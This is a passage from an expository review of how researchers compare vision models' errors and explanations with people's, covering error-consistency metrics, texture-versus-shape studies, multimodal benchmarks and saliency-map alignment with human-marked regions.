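Xu and colleagues' other measure, class-level error similarity, uses confusion matrices with the correct answers left out. For each true class, it compares how the person's and the model's wrong labels are distributed. It doesn't match individual images, so the person and the model need not have seen the same ones, and it can be applied to old experiments that published only a confusion matrix.

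The calculation starts by counting how often an observer gave each wrong label to images of class *i*. The researchers add one half to every count, so that no label has a probability of exactly zero:

πᵢ(k) = (fᵢ(k) + ½) / (nᵢ + C/2)

where fᵢ(k) is the number of images of class *i* that the observer wrongly labeled *k*, nᵢ is the observer's total number of errors on that class, and C is the number of classes. They do this for the person and the model and compare the resulting distributions, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

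JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σₖ P(k) log[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σₖ Q(k) log[Q(k)/M(k)]

M is the average of P and Q. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common. Suppose a person calls three quarters of the missed bears dogs and one quarter cats, while a model calls one quarter dogs and three quarters cats. Ignoring the added halves, the divergence is 0.19, and it would be 1 if the model called them all books.

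The last step combines the classes, giving more weight to those with more errors, and turns the distance into a similarity:

CLES = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ JSDᵢ)

Xu and colleagues describe the weights in two ways. In the main text, wᵢ is the two observers' total number of errors on class *i*. In the appendix, they divide this number by the total for all classes, so the weights add up to 1. The person and the model in the example made 50 and 90 errors, so if the average divergence were .2, the first version would give a similarity of 1/(1 + 140 × .2), or .03, and the second would give 1/1.2, or .83. A longer test lowers the similarity under the first version, even when the pattern of errors stays the same. The second version never gives a score below .5. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which weights produced it.

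Having few errors distorts this measure too, but it tends to make observers look more alike. Suppose there are sixteen classes, and a person and a model each misclassify a single bear, one as a cat and the other as a book. Adding the halves lowers the divergence from 1 to about .04, because the sixteen halves outweigh the one real error. If this happens in most classes, two accurate observers will appear very similar because there is little evidence of how they differ. The measure also doesn't compare errors image by image, so a person and a model can get a high score even if they make all their mistakes on different photographs.

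### Matching the difficulty of the images

All three measures need images that are difficult but still recognizable. The strength of a distortion is a poor guide to difficulty because blur and noise have no common scale. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, instead measure how far a distortion lowers people's accuracy, relative to how much people vary on undistorted images. In 11 of the 65 combinations of distortion type and strength they tested, people were not reliably better than the one in sixteen expected from guessing. They exclude these 11 because people barely agree with one another there, so a model's low agreement with people is not evidence about the model.

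Mixing easy and difficult images can also raise kappa. Suppose half the images are clear and half are heavily blurred, and two observers each get 95% of the clear ones and 25% of the blurred ones right. If their errors are unrelated within each half, kappa is zero for each half. Over all the images, however, it is .51, because both observers fail more often on the blurred ones. The benchmark that Wolff and colleagues studied avoids this by computing kappa separately for each strength of distortion and then averaging.

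Analyzing each condition separately removes only the differences in difficulty between conditions. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) found that ordinary image collections also mix easy and hard images. Some ImageNet photographs were "trivial", meaning every network tested labeled them correctly, and others were "impossible", meaning none did. A photograph may be impossible because its official label is wrong, for example. Images of both kinds raise kappa between almost any two observers, however those observers recognize objects.

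### Shared errors and shared strategies

Geirhos and colleagues regard consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Consistent errors are necessary because, as noted earlier, different answers imply different processing, at least for systems that always give the same answer to the same image.

Even people, whose visual systems presumably work in much the same way, had an average kappa of only .489 with one another in the earlier silhouette study. Some of the gap between .489 and 1 must come from lapses and guesses. A low kappa between a model and a person is therefore good evidence of different strategies only if the kappa between people is considerably higher on the same images. The model's and the person's accuracies must also allow a higher kappa, and there must be enough trials to rule out an unlucky sample.

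The second half of the claim follows from the sorting programs mentioned earlier, which produce the same list in different ways. In image recognition, the image itself can also lead different strategies to the same mistake. Xu and colleagues' 2026 paper describes "false leads", where a distortion hides the true class and suggests a particular wrong one. If blur makes a bear look like a dog, most observers may answer "dog", which raises both error consistency and misclassification agreement.

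A shared bias toward certain labels can have a similar effect. Two observers could label equal numbers of chairs and dogs without looking at the pictures, each saying "chair" at random nine times out of ten. Both would usually be right about the chairs and wrong about the dogs, so their kappa would be .64. Qian and colleagues argue that real comparisons have this problem. The output of networks trained on ImageNet's thousand categories has to be converted into the sixteen labels that people used. Geirhos and colleagues do this by averaging a network's confidences over all the ImageNet categories that belong to each label, a method they consider optimal. Qian and colleagues found that, for line drawings, this strongly biased networks toward some labels. They attribute much of the high agreement between networks to this shared bias.

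Qian and colleagues' alternative, decision variable correlation, removes the effect of the final choice. For two classes, such as cats and dogs, they find the direction in each system's activations that best separates them. They locate every image along that direction and correlate the two systems' positions within each class. The correlation is high when the cat images that one system places closer to the dogs are also closer to the dogs in the other system. A general preference for answering "dog" doesn't affect the result. But the method requires activations from both systems, so it can't be used on closed models, and with people or animals it requires brain recordings. Qian and colleagues used recordings from two monkeys.

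Even without false leads or biased labels, two strategies can produce similar errors because the cues they use usually occur together. A clear photograph of an elephant shows both its outline and its skin, so a person who relies on shape and a network that relies on texture will both recognize it. Both may fail when a distortion damages the two cues at once. Xu and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why convolutional networks make fairly human-like errors on mildly distorted images. To tell such strategies apart, researchers need images that the two strategies would classify differently, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

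## Do vision models make the same mistakes as people?

Vision models make the same mistakes as people only to a limited extent. The best models now recognize distorted images about as accurately as people, and often more accurately, but they still tend to fail on different images. Since 2018, models' mistakes have become more human-like on some kinds of images but barely more so on others.

### Early comparisons on distorted images

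Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, altered photographs in twelve ways, for example by adding noise, blurring or rotating them, or lowering the contrast. Most of the experiments had five or six participants, who gave 82,880 answers across all the experiments. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200, and clicked on one of sixteen categories. The researchers gave the same images to three convolutional networks.

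People and networks were about equally accurate when only the colors changed. People did better under every other distortion. Their advantage was small for low contrast and large for blur, rotation and uniform noise, which shifts every pixel's brightness by a random amount.

People and networks also gave different wrong answers. As the images became harder, people went on using all sixteen labels about equally often, while each network increasingly gave the same few labels. ResNet-152, for example, labeled almost every image a bottle under strong uniform noise. The overused labels changed from one distortion to another, and the frequency of each category in the training images did not fully explain which labels a network overused.

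Training on distorted images helped only with the same distortion. A network trained on uniform noise beat people on images with that noise. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, although the two look very similar to people. The participants had also never seen many of these distortions, so lack of practice can't fully explain the networks' failures.

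Rajalingham and colleagues compared the answers of people, rhesus macaques and six network designs image by image. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* reanalyzes their data and describes the task, in which participants saw an altered picture of an object for 100 ms and then chose which of two objects it had shown. People and macaques tended to find the same images hard, but the networks "significantly diverged from primate behavior".

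*Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior* found that macaques' performance across images correlated with people's at .77, and that of marmosets, which are much smaller monkeys, at .73. Animals with no words for the objects therefore find many of the same pictures difficult as people do. These correlations can't be compared with the kappa of .489 between people on silhouettes, because they use performance averaged over many trials, which removes much of the noise in single answers.

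### Texture and shape

Networks might fail on different images than people do because they rely on different cues. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. One image shows a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 labeled it an Indian elephant with 64% confidence, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

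The researchers made 1,280 such images from pictures of objects and textures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. They told participants that there was no right answer and that they should click on whatever they saw. The table includes only answers that matched one of the two cues.

| Observer | Followed the shape | Followed the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
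| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Many of the images were hard to recognize, and both people and networks gave a substantial share of answers that matched neither cue. The percentages therefore describe a preference between cues and don't measure accuracy.

Networks trained on ImageNet probably rely on texture because it is nearly enough to classify the photographs. BagNet-9, a network that can use only patches nine pixels wide, had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70% of them. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. Even after training on the repainted images, BagNet-9 had a top-five accuracy of only 10% on them. A ResNet-50 trained on them followed the shape in 81% of its cue-conflict answers,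 compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs. It also performed better than the ordinary ResNet-50 under almost every distortion except blur.

### Why networks agree with one another

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues measured the error consistency (kappa) of sixteen convolutional networks and ten people on cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes. On all three, the networks agreed with one another more than the people did. The highest kappa, .793, was between a network with 121 layers and one with 18.

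Agreement between networks and people was close to zero on the cue-conflict images and line drawings. On cue-conflict images, the average kappa with people was .068 for ResNet-50 and .080 for AlexNet, which dates from 2012, compared with .331 between people. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were no more consistent with people on these two sets. They were more consistent with people on silhouettes and less consistent on ordinary ImageNet photographs, though only two people had labeled the photographs.

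Differences in accuracy account for some of these low scores. As the previous section showed, ResNet-50 was so inaccurate on line drawings that its kappa with one participant could not have exceeded about .04. The cue-conflict result may have a similar cause, since a network that classifies by texture gets most images wrong when shape counts as the right answer. Networks probably agree with each other on line drawings partly because they share the bias toward certain labels that Qian and colleagues identified.

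Training data seem to explain much of the rest. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) suspected that networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts, meaning cues that predict the label in those photographs but not in general. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with four other networks, and the table gives the kappa for each pair.

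| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylized images | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same photographs | .74 | .56 | .68 | .71 | .59 |
| Vision transformer, same photographs | .67 | .43 | .41 | .68 | .48 |
| BagNet-9, same photographs | .31 | .17 | .32 | .14 | .44 |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | .44 | .09 | .10 | .67 | .27 |

A model with a different design but the same training photographs agreed with ResNet-50 more than a model with the same design trained on the repainted photographs did, although the difference was small for silhouettes. BagNet-9 agreed much less on most image sets, presumably because its tiny patches prevent it from learning some of the shortcuts the other models share. The researchers acknowledge that its fairly high score on cue-conflict images doesn't fit this explanation well.

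### The benchmark of 52 models

The same 2021 paper introduced model-vs-human, a benchmark that researchers still use widely. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers across 17 sets of images. Several people saw each image, which is necessary for measuring error consistency. The 52 models included 24 standard convolutional networks, several transformers, networks trained without labels, and models trained on 14 million to 940 million images, compared with 1.3 million for ImageNet.

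The best models were at least as accurate as people on most of the sets. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images, beat people by a large margin overall. Results on harder images are closer. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced new distortions designed to challenge models trained on images from across the web, and the best models were about as accurate as people. People did better than most models on mosaic and "glitched" images, while models were usually better with partly covered objects and altered brightness.

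Error consistency improved much less evenly than accuracy. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), people were still more accurate than the models, and more accurate models made errors more like people's. Models trained on large collections had the highest accuracy and error consistency. On sketches, a few of them agreed with people more than with standard networks, which no earlier model had done. On the other twelve sets, which included noise, low contrast and rotation, the models were more accurate than people, and the more accurate models were no more consistent with people.

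Part of this split may arise because accuracy limits kappa, and those limits rise as a model's accuracy approaches people's and fall once it exceeds theirs. But CLIP's errors were much more consistent with people's than Noisy Student's were, even though both models were trained on hundreds of millions of images, so a large training set alone doesn't ensure high consistency.

To find out what made CLIP different, Geirhos and colleagues used it to relabel all the ImageNet photographs and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. This network was no more robust than one trained on the original labels. A version of CLIP that used a ResNet-50 to process images also did badly on the distorted sets, so caption training alone wasn't enough either. The advantage seems to depend on combining caption training with a transformer.

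Language may still partly explain how people categorize images. In *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, Zhang and colleagues taught monkeys to sort images into two groups and compared them with people and networks. The monkeys behaved most like networks trained on images alone, while people were closer to networks trained on images with text. The monkeys learned to separate indoor from outdoor scenes and could apply the rule to new images, but they could not do the same for Eastern and Western cultural objects. Some human categories may therefore be hard to learn from images without cultural knowledge.

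The benchmark also showed that a preference for shape doesn't guarantee human-like robustness. Five of the networks had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to make a network fail. With stronger adversarial training, networks relied more on shape but coped worse with the benchmark's distortions. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

### How reliable the rankings are

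Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrapping described earlier to the model-vs-human results. People remained more consistent with one another than any model was with them. The order of the models was less certain, because every model's 95% interval overlapped with those of its neighbors. The resampled rankings had an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of .88 with the original, so about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. The ranking is therefore informative only about models more than a few places apart.

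The result was similar for the thirty models on Brain-Score whose errors best matched people's. A CLIP model came first, and any of the next nine could have been second.

Kappa is roughly .2 higher between two people than between a person and a model, but this gap may overstate how many more mistakes people share with one another. Klein and colleagues point out that two people are usually closer in accuracy than a person and a model, and that alone should make kappa higher between people.

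### Mild and severe distortions

An average over many distortions can also hide differences between types of model. Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same human data but grouped the images by the measure of human difficulty described earlier. They used statistical clustering to sort the combinations of distortion type and strength into four groups: about as easy as undistorted images, mildly difficult, severely difficult, and so difficult that people were guessing. They excluded the last group.

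People's patterns of wrong labels depended more on how difficult the images were than on the kind of distortion. The patterns for two different distortions of similar difficulty were more alike than one might expect from how different the images look. Grouping the images by difficulty separated the patterns much better (effect size .60) than grouping them by distortion type (.16).

For each of 31 models, the researchers averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement with people and divided the result by the same figure for pairs of people. Vision-language models did well throughout. The other two types changed places:

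| Distortion | Most human-like errors | Least human-like errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Vision-language models and convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Severe | Vision-language models and vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

The transformers had the lowest kappa with people on mild distortions, even though they were often more accurate than the convolutional networks. On severely blurred or noisy images, the convolutional networks' kappa with people fell almost to zero. The link between texture and shape described earlier may explain why convolutional networks agree better with people on mild distortions. Severe distortions destroy fine texture, and Xu and colleagues note that transformers depend on it less. No model came close to the human–human baseline in either group.

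The comparison can't establish that the networks' design causes these differences. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which learned from captioned images, so the types differ in training too. The transformer group also includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network. Only four people saw each condition, so the human baseline is uncertain.

The two measures of error sometimes gave opposite results for the same distortion. When contrast was very low, people agreed strongly about which images were hard but rarely chose the same wrong label, perhaps because they couldn't see the object and had no reason to prefer one wrong answer over another. For wrong labels, the gap between people's agreement with one another and their agreement with models was largest on blurred images.

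### Newer multimodal models

CLIP and BLIP are old by the standards of late 2026. *HumanVQA*, published in November 2026, covers twenty vision-language models, including much newer ones such as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. It uses 960 questions about images from ten existing benchmarks, and 153 people took part. Most questions had only two possible answers, so when a person and a model both got one of these wrong, they had given the same wrong answer.

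Participants saw an image either for 80 ms or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after the image. The last column gives the average kappa between one participant and the majority of the others.

| Condition | Time with image | Question first shown | Human accuracy | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | after the image | 66.9% | .37 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | before the image | 68.7% | .39 |
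| Free viewing | unlimited | after the image | 75.8% | .51 |
| Guided search | unlimited | before the image | 81.0% | .63 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate model, at 93.5%. The highest agreement between any model and the majority answer, in any condition, was a kappa of about .4, compared with .63 for people under guided search.

The real gap may be smaller than the difference between these two figures, because the models' kappa corrects for accuracy, while the participants' kappa seems to correct only for the agreement expected from guessing between two answers. Under guided search, 86% of participants gave the most common answer to a typical question. If people who are right 81% of the time agree on 86% of questions, their accuracy-corrected kappa is only about .5. The newest models' errors would then still be less human-like than another person's, but by a modest margin.

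The strong models also shared few failures on questions that people found manageable. Of 518 questions that people answered correctly under guided search, only two were answered incorrectly by nine or more of the eleven strongest text-generating models. Accurate models make few mistakes, so they will share few, but this still differs considerably from the results on line drawings, where the networks of 2020 tended to fail together.

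Researchers can also compare how people and models describe a scene. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, had nine models released between 2017 and 2025 each describe 200 images in a sentence. Half were simple photographs from a standard collection, and half were film scenes showing complicated social behavior. For each image, twenty people wrote descriptions and fifty others voted for the best one, which became the standard for judging the other descriptions.

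On the film scenes, the four older models did worse than even the lowest-ranked human descriptions. The five newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the top-ranked human descriptions. They did about as well on 100 scenes that had never been online, so they hadn't merely memorized famous films.

Murlidaran and Eckstein sorted the models' errors into five types. A model could miss an important object, misidentify it, recognize it but leave it out of the description, or mention something that wasn't there. The newer models had almost stopped making these four errors. The fifth type, relying on different parts of the image than people do, still occurred. To detect this, the researchers covered a third of the image at a time and measured how much each description changed. This gives only three values per image, so a single odd description could make a model seem to differ from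 people.

This study counts how often models depart from a good human description, but doesn't test whether models and people make mistakes on the same scenes. It shows that recent models rarely make the conspicuous mistakes of older systems, such as one model's report of a frisbee that wasn't in the picture. Recent models make so few errors on ordinary scenes that researchers will need harder material to measure any overlap with people's errors.

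### Is a brief glimpse a fair test?

In most of the object-recognition experiments, people saw each image for only 200 or 300 ms, followed by a noise pattern. Geirhos and colleagues chose this procedure to make the comparison fairer to the networks. A standard network processes an image in one pass from the first layer to the last, while later areas of the brain also send signals back to earlier ones. The procedure limits this feedback, but people can still recognize ordinary objects in less than 200 ms.

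The psychologist Chaz Firestone questioned comparisons of this kind in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. Someone who mistakes a blurred bear for a dog after seeing the image for 200 ms might recognize the bear if given two seconds. The error would then partly reflect the time limit, and a model that didn't make the same error wouldn't necessarily recognize bears differently.

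The objection weakens claims that models have overtaken people, but not the 2018 finding that people coped better with distortions, since more viewing time would only have increased their lead. Geirhos and colleagues accept that people might have done better with longer viewing, so they describe the best models as exceeding human "feedforward" performance. In *HumanVQA*, thirteen of the twenty models were more accurate than people who only glimpsed the image, but only six were more accurate than those under guided search.

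How closely a model's errors match people's also depends on how long the people saw the image. Six of the models in *HumanVQA* were dual encoders, which, like CLIP, process the image and the text separately. Their errors overlapped most with those of people who saw the image for 80 ms. The other fourteen models process the image and question together and generate text. The errors of eleven of these best matched those of people with unlimited viewing time, and the remaining three were the least accurate of the fourteen.

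Accuracy could explain this pattern, because the dual encoders were all less accurate than the other models, just as people were less accurate after a glimpse. The researchers paired models of the two kinds and removed questions until both models in each pair were equally accurate. The text-generating model then matched guided search best in only six of the sixteen pairs, and the dual encoder did so in none. The difference between the two kinds of model seems real but modest. It suggests that a 200 ms exposure, which suited the convolutional networks of 2018, is a poor reference for current chat systems.

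The researchers told twelve models to predict what a person would answer in a given condition, such as after an 80 ms glimpse. The instruction changed between 9% and 60% of the models' answers but brought them no closer to the answers people had given in that condition.

When people have more time, the few errors they still make on easy images are mostly lapses, which is the problem Wolff and colleagues described. This matters less on difficult questions, such as those in *HumanVQA*, where people with unlimited time were still wrong 19% of the time. How the images are displayed also affects performance. V\*, one of the ten benchmarks, asks about small details in large images. Its creators reported a human accuracy of 98.95%, but participants in *HumanVQA* reached only 60.6% under guided search, with chance at 50%. They saw the images at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in. Many of their errors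 probably came from details too small to see on the screen, and there is little reason to expect a model to make the same errors.

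## What does comparing explanations measure that the other two approaches do not?

Comparing explanations shows which part of an image led to a model's answer, while a record of wrong answers shows only which images the model fails on. Researchers estimate which pixels mattered most to the model's decision and check whether those pixels lie where people say the evidence is. They can do this for correct answers too, so the method works on clear photographs, where people and models make too few mistakes to compare.

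### From a saliency map to a score

The researcher first computes a saliency map for each image. The simplest method, Vanilla Gradients, calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the model's score for a label. Grad-CAM instead takes a late convolutional layer's maps of detected features, weights them by their effect on the score, and adds them up, which gives a smoother and coarser result. Other methods cover or reveal parts of the image and record how the model's confidence changes.

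These methods measure slightly different things. When a model already assigns a high probability to "dog", a tiny change to the dog's face may barely affect that probability, but covering the whole face may lower it sharply.

The researcher also needs a region that stands for the human explanation. Few image collections record people's reasons, so Bang and colleagues use annotations that already exist. For ImageNet photographs, the region is the area inside the bounding box, a rectangle around the labeled object. For portraits of smiling people, it is the area around the mouth.

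To compare the two, the researcher keeps only the most important pixels in the saliency map. Let S be this set of pixels and G the human-marked set. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, define three scores, where the bars stand for the number of pixels in a set:

intersection over union (IoU) = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

ground-truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

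Suppose the box around a dog holds 3,000 pixels, and 800 of the model's 1,000 most important pixels fall inside it, mostly on the dog's head. Together, the two sets cover 3,000 + 1,000 − 800 = 3,200 pixels, so IoU is 800/3,200, or .25. Ground-truth coverage is 800/3,000, or .27, and saliency coverage is 800/1,000, or .80. The model relied mainly on the dog, but its IoU is low because it did not use the whole body.

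The Pointing Game is less strict than IoU. It gives an image a score of 1 if the most important pixel lies inside the marked region and 0 if it doesn't. A model that relies on the dog's head scores 1, but one stray pixel can change the score. Bang and colleagues compute both IoU and the Pointing Game for every image, average each over the dataset, and call the result explanation alignment.

Unlike kappa, neither score corrects for chance. A random pixel has a 50% chance of landing in a box that fills half the picture. The three smile-detecting networks described at the start relied on different parts of the face, but for all three, the top pixel lay on facial skin in more than 99% of portraits. The skin region covers most of the face, so a high score on it provides very little information.

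### What a location adds to an answer

Boggust and colleagues applied their scores to a ResNet-50 and found differences among answers that an error record would simply mark as wrong. In a photograph of three dogs, the official label was "Border terrier" and the network answered "Blenheim spaniel". The pixels important to its answer were on a different dog from the one in the marked region, so the network may have been naming that other dog. When the network called a Samoyed (a white dog) an arctic fox, the important pixels did not overlap with the dog. Boggust and colleagues suggest that it relied on the snow. When it called a snowplow a pickup truck, it relied on the same vehicle that people had marked.

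Correct answers can also depend on an object's surroundings. The network recognized a horse cart from the horse, which was outside the box, and an electric locomotive from the tracks. A person might well use the same clues, so low overlap isn't always a fault.

### Shortcuts that accuracy hides

Bang and colleagues tested whether explanation alignment can expose a shortcut they had planted. They added a small colored square to the top-left corner of images of handwritten digits. One network learned from images in which each digit always had its own color, such as red for 0 and orange for 1. The other learned from images with randomly colored squares. The researchers used Vanilla Gradients for the saliency maps.

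| | Trained with random colors | Trained with matching colors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when colors match digits | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy when colors are random | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Top pixel on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Top pixel on the colored square | 0% | 93.7% |
| Average IoU with the digit | .29 | .09 |

The square covers only about 3% of the image, so 93.7% can't be chance. If we tested only on the images with matching colors, both networks would look excellent and make too few errors to compare. Comparing representations could miss the difference too, because every 3 in these images comes with the same color, so grouping them by color would put the same images together as grouping them by digit.

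The second test used a collection of celebrity portraits in which smiles are already more common among black-haired people than blond people. Bang and colleagues strengthened this link to 100 to 1 in the training images and 10 to 1 in the test images. A network trained on these biased portraits detected smiles in the biased test set with 93.6% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for a network trained on balanced portraits. On balanced test images, the biased network's accuracy fell to 66.2%, while the balanced network reached 92.4%. The pixel that Grad-CAM ranked highest was on the mouth in 26.3% of portraits for the balanced network and in none for the biased network.

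A network without this bias can also score close to zero. Among the three smile-detecting networks, all trained on balanced images, the one that relied mainly on the nose almost never had its top pixel on the mouth. Bang and colleagues accept that cheeks and eyes are also good evidence of a smile, and suggest that researchers could mark the whole face. But nearly every network might then score well, as the result for skin shows.

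Bang and colleagues say their method finds such problems without anyone having to suspect a particular shortcut. This is true of the colored square, but someone must still know where the proper evidence is. The shortcut must also appear in the test images, outside the marked region.

### Dependence on the saliency method

The results for 195 ImageNet models were harder to interpret. Average IoU ranged from 0 to .2 with Vanilla Gradients and from .1 to .6 with Grad-CAM, which the researchers could apply to 150 of the models. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but Vanilla Gradients tends to highlight rectangular blocks in transformers because they process images in patches. Bang and colleagues therefore advise against comparing scores between the two types of model.

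The scores did distinguish between similar networks with nearly equal accuracy. Three convolutional networks with 81–82% accuracy had average IoUs of .35, .47 and .57. But a higher score didn't predict how well a model would learn from one example of each category in CIFAR-100, the collection of small photographs mentioned earlier. Bang and colleagues say that explanation alignment may not predict how well a model generalizes, or that it may not matter for such simple pictures, which usually show a single object.

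*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applied six saliency methods to the same networks. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 that classified photographs of people as men or women. The last column measures faithfulness, which is how accurately a saliency map reflects what the model used. The test starts with a blank image and restores its pixels, beginning with those the map rates as most important. A high score means the model's confidence rises early.

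| Saliency method | Average IoU | Pointing Game | Insertion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | .130 | .308 | .688 |
| Grad-CAM++ | .142 | .291 | .663 |
| Integrated Gradients | .344 | .214 | .363 |
| Input × Gradient | .340 | .291 | .401 |
| Occlusion | .130 | .262 | .679 |
| RISE | .342 | .331 | .845 |

Integrated Gradients gave the highest IoU with the human regions but the lowest scores on the other two tests. So the maps that overlapped most with people's explanations were apparently the least faithful to the network. The insertion test may favor RISE, which also builds its maps by revealing parts of images, but that can't explain why Integrated Gradients scored lower than Grad-CAM. Switching from Grad-CAM to Integrated Gradients raised IoU by .21, while keeping Grad-CAM and switching the network to VGG-19 lowered it by only .01.

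*MAPS* (Muzellec, Kashef Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance with eleven network designs and twelve saliency methods. Switching to a different saliency method changed the maps far more than switching to a separately trained copy of the same network did.

The most direct evidence that saliency maps can mislead comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on medical scans and dog photographs to which they had added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, with each cue appearing in only one class. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to new images and counted how often the answer changed to that class. They compared these networks with others that ignored the cues.

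The maps revealed the tag and the stripes if the researcher already knew what to look for. They were less effective for the blur, and they sometimes pointed to a cue in networks that didn't use it. The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped participants who hadn't been told about possible cues recognize the faulty networks. Saliency maps didn't reliably help even those who knew about the cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to test such methods and argues that some of them may detect unknown cues after all.

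These results conflict less with the digit test than they seem to. Bang and colleagues measured overlap on images that contained the colored square, whereas one of Adebayo and colleagues' tests used only images without the cue, so there was no hospital tag for the map to highlight. The blur is a more serious problem for explanation alignment because it can be present in every test image and still barely show in the map.

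Bang and colleagues reply that averaging over many decisions reduces the effect of occasional bad maps. Averaging reduces random errors, but not systematic ones such as the rectangular blocks in transformers' maps. Boggust and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate problem, since even a perfect saliency method would leave people with thousands of maps to inspect. That is a fair defense of a tool for sorting images, but it doesn't justify concluding from a high score that a model made its decisions for the right reasons.

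Asking people to rate the maps doesn't solve this problem either. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people to rate 20 explanation methods. They point out that an explanation can be faithful to a model but unintelligible to people. Raters generally preferred the saliency maps of a ResNet-50 to those of CLIP and another vision transformer, perhaps because researchers developed many of the methods on ResNet-50.

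### Is the marked region a human reason?

A bounding box shows where an object is but not which parts of it people use. In the digit test, even the network trained on random colors had its top pixel outside both the digit and the square in about 30% of images. That empty space may have been useful to the network, since the gaps on the left side of a 3 distinguish it from an 8. Zhang and colleagues use object outlines in three of their eight datasets and describe them as proxies for human explanations.

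Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the object itself accounts for people's performance. Participants saw a picture for 100 ms and then chose which of two objects it had shown. When the researchers removed the background from 40 photographs, people were right 93% of the time. But their accuracy on each of these pictures correlated only .38 with their accuracy on the original photographs.

The researchers compared this with Bubbles, a method that reveals small random patches of an image over many trials and records which patches help people answer correctly. Pictures that kept the most useful regions gave a correlation of .56, though people were right only 83% of the time. Part of the difference may come from people's high accuracy on isolated objects, which leaves little variation to correlate. Still, the result suggests that people's difficulty with a photograph depends on more than how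 visible the object is.

Bubbles needed about 36,000 trials for the 40 photographs. Muzellec and colleagues' own method, MAPS, needs fewer. It keeps only the pixels that a network's saliency map ranks highest and tests whether people find the same pictures easy or hard as they did with the full photographs. With the best combination of network and saliency method, people were right at least 84% of the time, even with only 5% of the pixels visible. Their performance matched that on the original photographs slightly better than with Bubbles, but the difference was not statistically reliable. This approach tests a map by its effect on behavior, so nobody has to draw a region in advance.

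Bang and colleagues acknowledge that any choice of human explanation is subjective and that one decision can have several good explanations. They suggest scoring a model against several regions, as they did with parts of the face, and studying how people combine features.

### Collecting importance maps from people

Other researchers had already collected more detailed human explanations through online games. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) introduced Clicktionary, in which one player marks the parts of a picture that seem most useful for recognizing the object. The other player sees only those parts and tries to name the object as quickly as possible. In a later version, ClickMe, a neural network replaces the second player, which makes data much easier to collect. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues used ClickMe to collect nearly half a million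 maps in *Learning what and where to attend* (2018).

An importance map records how likely players were to mark each pixel. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that players favored the front or face of an object, whereas an outline treats every part equally. The maps record what people believe is important, and people may be wrong about how their own vision works. But Linsley and colleagues found that the marked features helped people categorize pictures quickly, and helped more than features that merely stand out.

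Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the ClickMe maps with saliency maps from 84 networks. They correlated the two maps for each image and divided the result by the correlation between maps from two halves of the players, which was .66. DenseNet121 scored highest, at 38% of this human level, while ConvNeXt, the most accurate network, reached only 22%. Because players tend to mark the middle of a picture, the researchers also used the average of all human maps as a prediction for every image, whatever it showed. Only 42 of the 84 networks did better than this average.

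Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, those with higher accuracy tended to match people less well. Fel and colleagues found this trend with ClickMe, whose players might have learned to mark whatever their computer partner recognized, and also with Clicktionary, where both players were human. The saliency method could still be causing the trend, since the researchers used simple gradients for every network. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that the trend remained after the researchers shrank the maps by a factor of sixteen, so fine-grained noise in the gradients is probably not the whole cause.

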